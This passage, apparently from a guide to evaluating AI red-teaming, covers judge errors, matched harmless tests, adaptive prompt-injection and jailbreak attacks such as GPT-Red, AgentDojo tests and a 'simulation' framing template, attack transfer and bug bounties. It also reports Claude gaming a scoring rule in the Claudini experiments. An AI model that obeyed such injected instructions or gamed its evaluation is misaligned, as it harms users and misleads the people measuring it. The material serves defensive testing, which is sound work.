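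The same study collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. That result probably understates how well judges do overall, since the selection left out all the plain refusals, which are easy to score. But the flagged answers determine the attack success rate, so the human check of each new version should concentrate on them. Adding more judges helps less. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success, which should remove many isolated mistakes, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong.

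If the judge changes between two tests, a system can seem to get worse when it hasn't. Suppose the judge catches every successful attack, but an update raises its false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%. If 2% of attacks truly succeed in both tests, the measured success rate would still rise from about 3% to about 5%. Rescoring the saved answers from both tests with one judge prevents this.

Kaplan argues that a constant judge's biases cancel out in such a comparison. This holds only if the judge makes the same errors on both versions, which may not be the case if the new version writes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet one scores 46% and the other 60%. The scores differ because the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but catches 90%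 and wrongly flags 30% on the second. Researchers testing real models have reported that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The human check should therefore include a sample of answers that the judge considered safe, and measure false alarms and missed successes separately for each version.

### When a system blocks more of everything

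A safety classifier that blocked half of all messages at random would halve the attack success rate, but it would also block half of all harmless requests. This would look like a large improvement if only attacks were compared, so each comparison needs a matching test of harmless requests.

The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones in subject, vocabulary, length and any disguise. If a garden centre's assistant must not explain how to poison someone with a plant, a matching harmless request might be "Which plants are dangerous to dogs?" Both versions should be tested on both sets, and the harmless set needs to be large enough to detect the change that matters. Detecting a rise in wrongly refused requests from 2% to 4% also takes about 1,140 independent harmless requests per version.

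If attacks succeed less often and the system refuses harmless requests about as often as before, it has probably become better at telling attacks from harmless requests. If it also refuses more harmless requests, the operator has to decide whether the added protection justifies the extra refusals. AISI suggests that kinds of misuse with few harmless applications may be easier to defend against without hurting legitimate users. A strict filter might be acceptable for requests about biological weapons but not for ordinary questions about computer security.

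The prompts in the harmful set also have to be ones the system should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Only one of the ten prompts about political activities was one that a model would clearly break OpenAI's policy by answering. If the suite contained prompts like these, an update that reduced needless refusals would look like a security failure.

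Technical faults can distort both tests. They are easy to mistake for refusals, so the team should count time-outs and empty replies separately, as Kaplan did with questions that the reasoning model never finished answering.

### Measuring effort when attackers adapt

Success rates are harder to interpret when attackers adapt to the system, since the result depends on how hard they try. CAISI's success rate against one agent rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with a new one. For adaptive tests, a more useful measure is the effort needed to reach a fixed goal, such as a universal jailbreak. Effort can be measured in expert time, computing, number of requests or, as in FAR.AI's ranking, money.

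AISI timed how long it took to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. It took 10 minutes for the first system and over 7 hours for the second. An attack that was already public worked on the first, while the second required a new one. The two attacks worked about equally well, so success rates alone would not have shown the roughly 40-fold difference in effort.

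However, the time an expert needs to break a system depends heavily on luck. Suppose two systems are equally hard to break and an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work. If one expert attacked each system once, the two times would differ by a factor of three or more in half of such comparisons, and by a factor of ten or more in 18%. A gap as large as AISI's would occur about 5% of the time, so it is probably more than luck. But a rise from two hours to six would, on its own, be very little evidence that a system had become harder to break.

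Testers' skill and prior knowledge also affect how long an attack takes. The 10-minute result depended on a public attack the testers already knew. If someone published the jailbreak for the second system, the next expert might also need only minutes, even though the system had not changed. The two systems also differed in more than their release dates, so the comparison cannot show the effect of any one update. AISI also found large differences between recent systems, which it attributes mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

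Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This 30-fold difference within a single model is almost as large as the difference between the two systems. AISI's later result of about six hours for GPT-5.5 concerned cyberattacks, so it does not show that defences had weakened since the 7-hour test.

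Expert hours also don't measure the work that machines do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's testers using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to one system. A better algorithm could reduce expert hours while using more computing, so a team should record both, along with the number of requests.

An operator can make a fairer comparison by having the same experts attack both versions. Half should start with the old version and half with the new one, because experts will reuse what they learn from the first version they attack. The team should fix the goal and the time limit in advance, and record an unsuccessful attempt as, say, "more than 20 hours" instead of leaving it out. Even then, detecting a doubling of the average time would take roughly 33 successful attacks per version, under the same simple assumption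 about luck. Few operators can collect that many. With a handful of experts, they can expect to detect a roughly tenfold change, and should treat smaller differences as a reason to look more closely at how each attack worked.

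## Testing with attackers who adapt

When an attack from a fixed suite fails, the testing program records the failure and runs the next attack. A real attacker would look at the response, guess what went wrong and try something else. An adaptive test copies this behaviour, so its results depend heavily on who or what is attacking.

### How the attack loop works

Suppose a veterinary clinic has an AI assistant that reads email and manages appointments, and a tester wants to write an email that makes it cancel another client's appointment. The assistant ignores the tester's first email but asks the receptionist about the second. Neither attack worked, but the second came closer, so the tester scores it higher, revises it and sends it again. A fixed suite would count both emails simply as failures.

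In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of loop as the structure most adaptive attacks share, whether programs or people carry them out. Scoring can be the hardest step to automate, because a program can't improve its attempts if the only feedback is that they all failed. The paper's search program used one language model to propose changes and another to comment on each attempt and rate it from 1 to 10.

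Attackers are more likely to succeed when they can learn from earlier attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the paper on OpenAI's automated attacker, compared two ways of using the same number of queries. In one, the attacking model made independent attempts. In the other, it saw the target's earlier responses and refined its attack. The second method broke more targets, and its advantage was largest when the attacker had many queries.

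### An upgrade that resisted the old attacks

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents that used it resisted known prompt injections much better than agents that used the previous version.

CAISI then worked with AISI's red team to write attacks specifically for the new model. They used AgentDojo, a public test framework in which an agent encounters hidden instructions while doing ordinary tasks with simulated tools. The testers developed their attacks on a random selection of tasks in an office setting, then measured them on other tasks they had set aside from the same setting. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

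Setting some jobs aside was important because testers who keep adjusting an attack to one job may produce one that works nowhere else. These attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which simulate travel booking, banking and workplace chat. A criminal could probably practise on one agent and then attack another without knowing much about the second agent's setting.

The experiment does not show whether the upgrade made agents safer overall, because the testers did not put the same effort into new attacks on the old version, which might have been even easier to break. The model is two years old, so the 81% is a poor guide to current agents. The gap between the old attacks and the new ones is more useful, since it shows how far a replayed suite can understate the risk.

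### Twelve defences that failed

Nasr and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale in October 2025. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

They used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text would help the attack succeed. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model is trained against the defence and rewarded for doing well. Search programs propose many variations and keep the best. The fourth kind came from people, including more than 500 in an online competition. The table gives one example from each of the four families of defence.

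| Defence | Idea | Success of stored attacks | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Mark the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Train the model on known kinds of injection | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screen text with a separate filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, protecting Llama 3.3 70B | Run the agent twice and compare its actions | 23% | 95% |

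Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini without any added defence and with each of seven defences. The stored attack never worked on the eight set-ups, while adaptive search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. An operator who retested with only the stored attack could have removed the best of these defences and seen no change in the score.

The researchers chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. They also assumed a well-equipped attacker. For example, their search program had access to a filter's confidence that a text was malicious, which an outsider often lacks. They were testing whether each defence could be broken rather than how much work it would take, but it often took little. In the set-ups where they ran the search program, the median number of queries before its first success ranged from 13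 to 110, counting only the scenarios it eventually broke.

They left out one type of defence, in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Attacks on such an agent would have been bound to fail in most of their scenarios. The agent is less useful because it can't change its plan in response to what it reads, but a clinic might accept that limit for a task such as sending reminders.

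### People and search on the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with their search program on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. The human attackers collectively broke all 29, while the program broke 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues concluded that operators could not yet rely on automated attacks alone.

The comparison favoured people because up to about 500 of them tried each scenario, while the program had only one run. Somebody in a group that large would probably succeed even if each person had little chance. Nasr and colleagues expect that several separate runs would have helped the program a lot, since its results varied widely from run to run.

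Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke about 75% of them, roughly two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two people. People were also at a disadvantage because nobody told them which defences they were facing, and they put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The experiment shows that 500 people together beat one run of a program. Nobody matched the hours, computing or money on the two sides, so it does not show whether an expert would beat a program given the same resources. The crowd's combined result is also of little use to an operator who can hire only two experts.

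### Automated attackers in 2026

Automated attacks have since broken commercial defences, including one that people had rarely broken. People spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the classifiers that Anthropic developed to guard its models, and found only one fully successful attack. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated method found a universal jailbreak for these classifiers, which took about $330 and 660,000 queries. The method also succeeded against the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5, in a run that cost about $210.

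But the $330 doesn't include the human work. AISI's researchers spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. The program attacked only the classifier. It got past the model behind the classifier by using a jailbreak that people had found. The accounts that AISI used against GPT-5 were also exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have been banned after so many blocked messages.

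GPT-Red provides the most direct comparison between automated and human attackers. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. The scenarios came from a public prompt-injection competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and OpenAI had not trained GPT-Red on them.

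The 13% is far below the 100% that people achieved in the earlier study, probably because the two figures count different things. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. Wallace and colleagues describe their comparison as one of average success rates, which would include the failures of weaker attackers. GPT-Red is clearly much better than the average human attack on a defined task, but it is less certain how it compares with the best people.

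GPT-Red has also successfully attacked a system in everyday use, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI was already using a trained attacker on a released browser agent in 2025, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

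AI agents can also develop attack methods. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code more than 30 published methods and had the agents improve on them under a fixed computing budget. In the November 2026 version of the paper, the best new method succeeded on up to 80% of requests about weapons of mass destruction against an open-weight safety model from OpenAI, while existing methods stayed below 50%. An earlier abstract gave up to 40% for the agents and at most 10% for existing methods. The agents' relative advantage shrank between versions, which is consistent with the paper's finding that tuning the settings alone improves existing attacks a lot.

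The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm. The agents' methods need access to a model's internal calculations, which outsiders do not have for closed models such as GPT-5.6. Anyone who runs an open-weight model should assume that attackers have this access. The methods also worked on unfamiliar targets. Some developed on small, unrelated models reached a 100% success rate against Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method, though the goal was only to make the model print one particular word.

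Results from hacking exercises are consistent with this. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The people who automated their attacks may also have been more skilled, so automation may not explain the whole difference. In another test the paper cites, leading models working alone solved up to 61% of 70 challenges, and on difficult ones they were over 5,000 times as efficient as people. This is relevant to penetration testing, but attackers in a challenge are given a goal, while penetration testers often have to find out what is worth attacking.

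### What people still add

A good program now seems likely to outperform most human testers when someone has already defined the goal and where the attack will go. The 2025 view that people are the better attackers therefore no longer holds for every part of the job.

Testing still needs people to notice goals and routes that nobody has defined. Wallace and colleagues say their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it misses. In training, OpenAI gave GPT-Red a goal and a specific place to insert its text. At the clinic, a program set up to attack through the body of an email might never test whether the assistant also reads the file names of attached photos.

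Somebody also has to check what the program counts as success. One of the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing important about the defence. In one run of the *Claudini* experiments, Claude ran out of real improvements and began exploiting the scoring rules, for example by making its attacks longer than the limit allowed. Its score improved, but the attacks were no better on new targets. A person should read the successful attacks, and the team should rerun them on tasks the program has not seen.

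Many operators can't use the strongest automated attackers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, and AISI has withheld its code and some details of its method. But general models are already useful. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the average human attack when it had to write a single attack without seeing the target's responses, and did much better when it could test its ideas first. On ten harder tasks that involved stealing data, it kept up with GPT-Red on the easier ones, then stopped making progress.

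For most operators, it makes sense to have a program try thousands of wordings on known attack routes, and to have people look for new routes and judge the results. A team that can do only one should probably choose people after adding a new tool, when the routes are still unclear, and a program after a model upgrade that leaves the tools unchanged.

### How attacks age

Published attacks can stop working within months or keep working on the next generation of models. FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked every time on its successor. But when Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, none worked. A type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

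The difference probably depends more on what developers do than on the age of the attack. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on large numbers of injections, while DeepSeek's new model evidently had no effective protection against a jailbreak that was already public. An operator can't know in advance which case applies, so it isn't safe to base a retesting schedule on how long attacks typically last.

*RedEvoAgent* (2026) tested several attack tools on current coding agents. Three older tools, which add computer-generated or template text to a request, often had a lower success rate than the plain harmful request, apparently because the extra text looked suspicious. Attacks that made the request appear to mean something else worked better. No single tool worked on every combination of model and agent software, so *RedEvoAgent* combines them. In one set-up, its combined attacks succeeded 92.8% of the time,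 compared with 81.1% for a strong single tool.

An automated attacker can become outdated in much the same way as a fixed suite. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in a user's message, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues also ran tougher tests, using strong attacks and whole types of task that they had kept out of training. These tests used indirect injections, which arrive in material the agent reads, and between 11% and just under 50% of them succeeded against GPT-5.6, depending on the set. The two results involve different kinds of injection, so training may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer that trains a model against one attacker should test it with another.

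### How attacks spread between models

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their competition and reran them on 15 models. The success rate depended strongly on which model each attack had originally worked on. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against the others, depending on the model, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus.

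Only 44 of the attacks came from Opus, and participants could adapt a successful attack on one model for use on the next, which may have exaggerated how easily attacks transfer. The pattern is still strong enough to be useful. An operator who borrows attacks should look for ones that beat well-defended systems, because resisting attacks written for weak models is poor evidence that a system is secure.

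Transfer results can also overstate how much an upgrade improves security. Attacks in the collection succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may well be more secure, but the collection included attacks developed against the older model and none developed against the newer one. CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that new attacks developed against Gemini 3 Pro would succeed more than 16% of the time.

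Even strong attackers find many weaknesses that are specific to one model. In an early training run, GPT-Red attacked nine models, and the attacks it found for one often failed on the other eight. Timm and colleagues' ranking similarly showed that some jailbreak techniques worked widely, while others depended on the model and the subject. Attacks developed for other models are therefore an easy way to start a test, but they can't replace attacks developed against the operator's own system.

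### Writing the test brief

The instructions testers receive can change what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, detail and time allowed, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An automated attacker followed each version, making 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Naming a broad kind of harm or one very specific act led to more successful attacks than naming something in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm.

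The result about detail is the firmer one, because the researchers varied detail within each set of instructions. The five original sets differed in many ways at once, so something else about them could explain the apparent effects of examples and definitions. The attackers were language models, and people may react differently. It still seems wise to give testers one open goal and a few specific ones, and to store the brief with the results. If next year's testers get a different brief, a change in their findings may be due to the brief rather than the system.

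Testers should control whatever a real attacker could control, and their brief should list it. At the clinic, that includes incoming emails and attachments but not the system prompt. Testers can practise on a copy of the system, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine, and then confirm their best attacks on the real one. The operator should not ban their accounts during the test, but it should check afterwards whether its normal monitoring would have stopped the testers. An attack that needs 660,000 queries is much less dangerous if the account would be banned after 100.

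**Knowledge of the defences.** Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. Their search program succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% with them. An operator could hold back the details on the first day of testing and reveal them on the second. If the testers break the system only on the second day, the defence depends partly on secrecy, and a leak or a former employee could undo it.

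A test should last much longer than a successful attack is likely to take. If an expert needs seven hours on average to break a system, with the same chance of success in every hour, a seven-hour test would find a break only 63% of the time. Reaching 95% would take 21 hours. For automated search, several separate runs are probably better than one long run. The program in Nasr and colleagues' study mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 allowed queries.

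**Fresh and returning testers.** People who have attacked the system before can start quickly and will recognise an old weakness in a new form. New people are more likely to bring methods that the first team never considered. Individual skill and style also matter a lot. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, one person submitted every version of a template that presented the situation to the agent as a simulation. The template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, and a team without that person might have missed the approach.

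A good arrangement is to hire at least one returning tester and one new one, and to have them work separately at first so the operator can see how much their findings overlap before they pool their ideas. If the budget covers only one person, a new tester is usually the better choice, as long as the fixed suite already contains the earlier team's findings.

The table shows what a brief for the clinic might contain. The amounts of time and computing are examples, not standards.

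| Part of the brief | Instructions for the clinic's test |
|---|---|
| System | The exact model version, system prompt, filters and tools, with the date |
| Goals | Make the assistant act against a client's interests in any way; cancel another client's appointment; reveal a client's address |
| Attacker's control | Emails and attachments from outside the clinic |
| Knowledge | Only what a client would know on the first day, then full details of the defences |
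| Effort | One returning and one new expert for three days each, plus five automated runs of 200 queries for each specific goal |
| Limits | No real clients' records, and no messages to real clients |
| Success | The assistant takes the forbidden action or reveals the information, whatever it tells the receptionist |

Testers should save every attempt, including its place in the sequence and the time or number of queries used. Saving the failures lets the next team see what has been tried and which attacks came close. Testers should also record which part of the system stopped each attack. If an attack got past the model and only the filter blocked it, it belongs in the fixed suite, because a later change to the filter could let it through.

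The team also needs to know how reliably each successful attack works before storing it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Repeating each new attack ten times would give a rough success rate. If an attack works half the time, a suite that tries it five times will miss an unfixed weakness only about 3% of the time.

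## Using bug bounties and open competitions between tests

A hired team stops looking for weaknesses when its contract ends, and the owner may update the system a week later. A bug bounty can keep outsiders looking between tests. The owner pays mainly for results, but has little control over how many people take part, how hard they try or when they lose interest.

### Finds fall quickly after launch

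The clearest figures on how bounty finds decline over time come from ordinary software. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies. The number of bugs found per week usually peaked within weeks of launch, then fell roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.40, where *t* is the time since launch.

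The table shows what this means for a programme that gets ten valid reports in its first week and then follows the curve exactly.

| Week | Finds that week | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 30 |
| 13 | 3.6 | 68 |
| 26 | 2.7 | 108 |
| 52 | 2.1 | 168 |
| 104 | 1.6 | 260 |

The total number of finds grows roughly as *t*^0.6, where *t* is the time since the programme began. By week 52, the weekly rate is about a fifth of what it was in week one, and 40% of the first year's finds came in the first three months. Doubling the programme's length multiplies the total by only about 1.5 (2^0.6), so a second year adds about half as many finds as the first.

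Individual programmes can differ widely. Bug discoveries stayed almost constant in Twitter's programme but peaked months after launch in that of VKontakte, a Russian social network. The data also end in February 2016, long before AI tools changed how people look for bugs.

A decline in bug bounty reports could mean that fewer weaknesses remain or that fewer people are looking. Maillart and colleagues could not fully separate the two because they had no record of the hours people spent, but they found that people move on to newer programmes. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme.

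People have good reason to leave a bug bounty programme, because as they aim for more finds in it, their chance of success falls faster than the total reward grows. Based on the exponents that Maillart and colleagues estimated, the expected payoff from aiming for 20 finds in one programme is about 27% lower than from aiming for ten, even before counting the extra work. For someone who spreads the work over many programmes, the expected payoff from aiming for 20 is about 14% higher than from aiming for ten.

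Recruiting newcomers matters more than longer effort by the same people, because each person's skills and habits reveal some bugs and miss others. Once those bugs are gone, the next one is much harder for that person to find, though it may be easy for someone else. Programmes with twice as many participants had about 2.1 times as many finds, while doubling a programme's length gave only 1.5 times as many. The first figure may be partly due to famous companies having both more participants and more software to attack. Even so, Maillart and colleagues advise programme owners to focus on recruiting people who have never taken part rather than keeping those who have already done well.

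They also suggest treating a major update like a new launch, by pointing out what has changed or temporarily raising rewards. If every relaunch restarted the curve, four 13-week campaigns would produce 272 finds in a year, compared with 168 from one continuous programme. The real gain would probably be smaller, because relaunching an unchanged system to the same people gives them little new to find. The best time for a campaign is therefore just after a change that has passed the operator's own tests.

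### Higher rewards or more people

Owners often try to revive a bounty by paying more. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main programme for bugs in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, but kept rewards for the least sensitive systems the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July.

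Google received about 13 more bugs a month after changing its bug bounty rewards, a rise of 37%. The rise might have happened without the change, since tests for a sudden jump in July were inconclusive for bugs overall. The evidence is better for the most sensitive systems, where Google received three more bugs a month. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. Two other Google programmes, whose rewards had not changed, saw no significant change in any of these measures.

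The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers. None of this group had moved from another Google programme, though some may have come from other companies' bounties. Existing participants also shifted towards the most valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues think that most participants come across bugs while using Google's products or hunt for them as a hobby, so extra money matters mainly to the few who earn much of their living from bounties.

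Attracting those few was expensive. The number of high- or critical-severity bugs Google received rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, while the average payment rose from about $2,300 to $7,600. Google's monthly bill for these bugs therefore rose from roughly $23,000 to $116,000, an increase of about $17,000 for each additional bug. More than half of the increase came from paying more for the number of bugs Google was already getting.

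The two studies support spending on higher prizes to get skilled people to attempt something difficult, such as a universal jailbreak, and on recruiting to get a larger or more varied crowd, since higher prizes are a poor way to attract one. For example, a company that has just opened its assistant to Spanish speakers would probably learn more by inviting 50 of them to attack it than by doubling the reward for its existing English-speaking participants.

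### A competition where successes kept coming

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people competed over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes by attacking AI agents with prompt injections. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. For every model, later attempts succeeded about as often as earlier ones, which seems at first to contradict the bounty curve.

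However, the two studies count different things. In a bounty, the first person to report a bug gets paid, and later reports of the same bug are duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack only if somebody had already used exactly the same text on the same model in the same scenario. A participant who found an attack that worked could therefore change a few words and score another success. The simulation template alone accounted for 63 successes in nearly identical wordings, though a company whose model was vulnerable to it would probably have paid for it only once.

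Some models' totals rose faster for a while after someone found a trick that worked widely. No developer repaired its model during the competition, so a successful trick could keep working until the end. The Arena's curve is also plotted against attempts, while the bounty curve is plotted against weeks. If people lose interest and make fewer attempts, finds per week can fall while finds per attempt stay the same.

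Suppose a crowd gets 40 successes in its first thousand attempts, using 12 different tricks, and another 40 in its fifth thousand, of which only one uses a new trick. The system is still as easy to break, but the owner is learning almost nothing new and should stop paying for attacks until it has fixed the ones it knows about. An operator running a competition should therefore plot successes and new tricks as separate lines.

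The share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is also useful, because repeating a trick in the same scenario doesn't raise it. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the main scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. The attack success rates for the two models, 8.5% and 0.5%, differ by a much larger ratio. Unlike a stranger attacking a deployed agent, attackers in the Arena could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

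Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold a round every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. This would roughly match the pace of OpenAI's flagship releases. New scenarios make it harder for developers to train on the test, but they make rounds harder to compare, because a lower success rate might only mean that the new scenarios were more difficult. Reusing a few unpublished scenarios from one round to the next would make the comparison easier.

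CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions are especially valuable for models that already resist known attacks. For most operators, the results are more useful for choosing a model than for testing a finished product, because the Arena doesn't include their system prompt, filters or tools. But the organisers have published the competition's software, so a company could adapt it to run a small contest on its own agent.

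### From campaigns to a standing programme

OpenAI's bounties for biology safeguards have changed from separate campaigns into a continuous programme. The main goal in each campaign was to find one prompt that would get the model to answer every dangerous biology question on a list. In 2025, some of the questions also covered chemistry.

| Start | System | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
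| 29 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| 16 September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| 28 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000 |
| Announced 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later leading models | Not stated in the announcement | $50,000 |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) gives the terms of the third campaign, and heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* gives its testing dates, 28 April to 27 July.

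Separate campaigns leave gaps. More than seven months passed between the start of testing on GPT-5 and on GPT-5.5. The timing improved in 2026, when testers could start on GPT-5.5 five days after OpenAI published the model's system card. The standing programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in July can add new models without a new round of applications. If the Maillart curve applies, each new model should also bring back some of the interest that a long-running bounty loses.

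After 27 July, the standing programme covered only GPT-5.6, so anyone still using GPT-5.5 was relying on a model outside the bounty. An operator that lets customers stay on an old version should keep paying for attacks on it until the last customer has moved, or tell the remaining customers that it has stopped paying for them.

OpenAI also chooses who takes part. It takes applications continuously, which lets it keep bringing in new people, but past applicants don't have to reapply, so the same group could easily end up attacking every model. The larger prize may attract a few specialists, as Google's did, but it can't increase the number of participants unless OpenAI admits more applicants.

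### Two crowds and one kind of defence

Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers show how much a result can depend on who takes part and when the test stops. In the first, a bug bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody found one.

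In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration of an improved version, with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

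The second crowd may not have been better than the first, because the tests differed in other ways. The prototype in the first test refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic had reduced this problem by the time of the demonstration, so the second crowd probably faced a less strict system. An automated grader also told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The demonstration started without cash prizes, and the first complete success came about three days after Anthropic announced them.

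Luck could also explain the difference. If both systems were equally strong and a universal jailbreak took an average of 3,700 hours to find, a crowd that spent 3,000 hours would find none about 44% of the time. If the demonstration had lasted five days instead of seven, neither of Anthropic's tests would have found a universal jailbreak.

Willison (2025) was also disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty asked only for universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. The demonstration gave more information about partial success, because Anthropic published how many people passed each level. If more people reach level six in each campaign, the owner has an early warning that the defence may be weakening, even though nobody has reached level eight.

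### Uneven effort and secret results

Participants in open competitions attack what they find interesting, profitable or easy. In the Arena, they could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a small number of skilled people had a large influence on the results. The organisers hid the models' names and listed the models in a different order for each person so that well-known models would not get all the attention. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. The number of people attacking a model had no clear relation to the success rate of those attacks, which makes it more likely that the differences between models were real.

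A company running a bug bounty can direct participants toward neglected parts of its product. If they spend all their time on a chatbot's conversation window and ignore its new refund tool, the company could pay double for attacks on the refund tool for a month. To do this, the company needs to know which parts participants have tried. Valid reports show only where attacks succeeded, so participants should use special accounts whose activity the company can log.

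Secrecy makes it even harder to judge how much effort participants put in. OpenAI had participants in its two 2025 campaigns sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the terms for GPT-5.5 and the standing programme are similar. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. There is good reason to keep a working biology jailbreak secret, but outsiders can't learn from participants how many people tried, for how long, or whether anybody won.

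The owner could publish those numbers without revealing any attacks, as Anthropic did after its demonstration. Dziemian and colleagues went further by giving each AI company the attacks on its own models, giving the British and American government institutes the full set, and publishing 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which had worked on any closed model. Someone shown a bounty as evidence of security should ask for at least the dates, the versions in scope, the number of active participants, their hours or attempts, and the number of distinct weaknesses they found, because a bounty with none of these figures is weak evidence even if its prize is large.

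### Floods of machine-written reports

In 2026 several bounties attracted too many reports rather than too little interest. The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices. Its small team had paid for security reports for years, and by 2025 it was receiving large numbers of confident, machine-written reports about bugs that did not exist.

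LWN reported that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried several remedies. A form asked people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned people could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough. The project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026.

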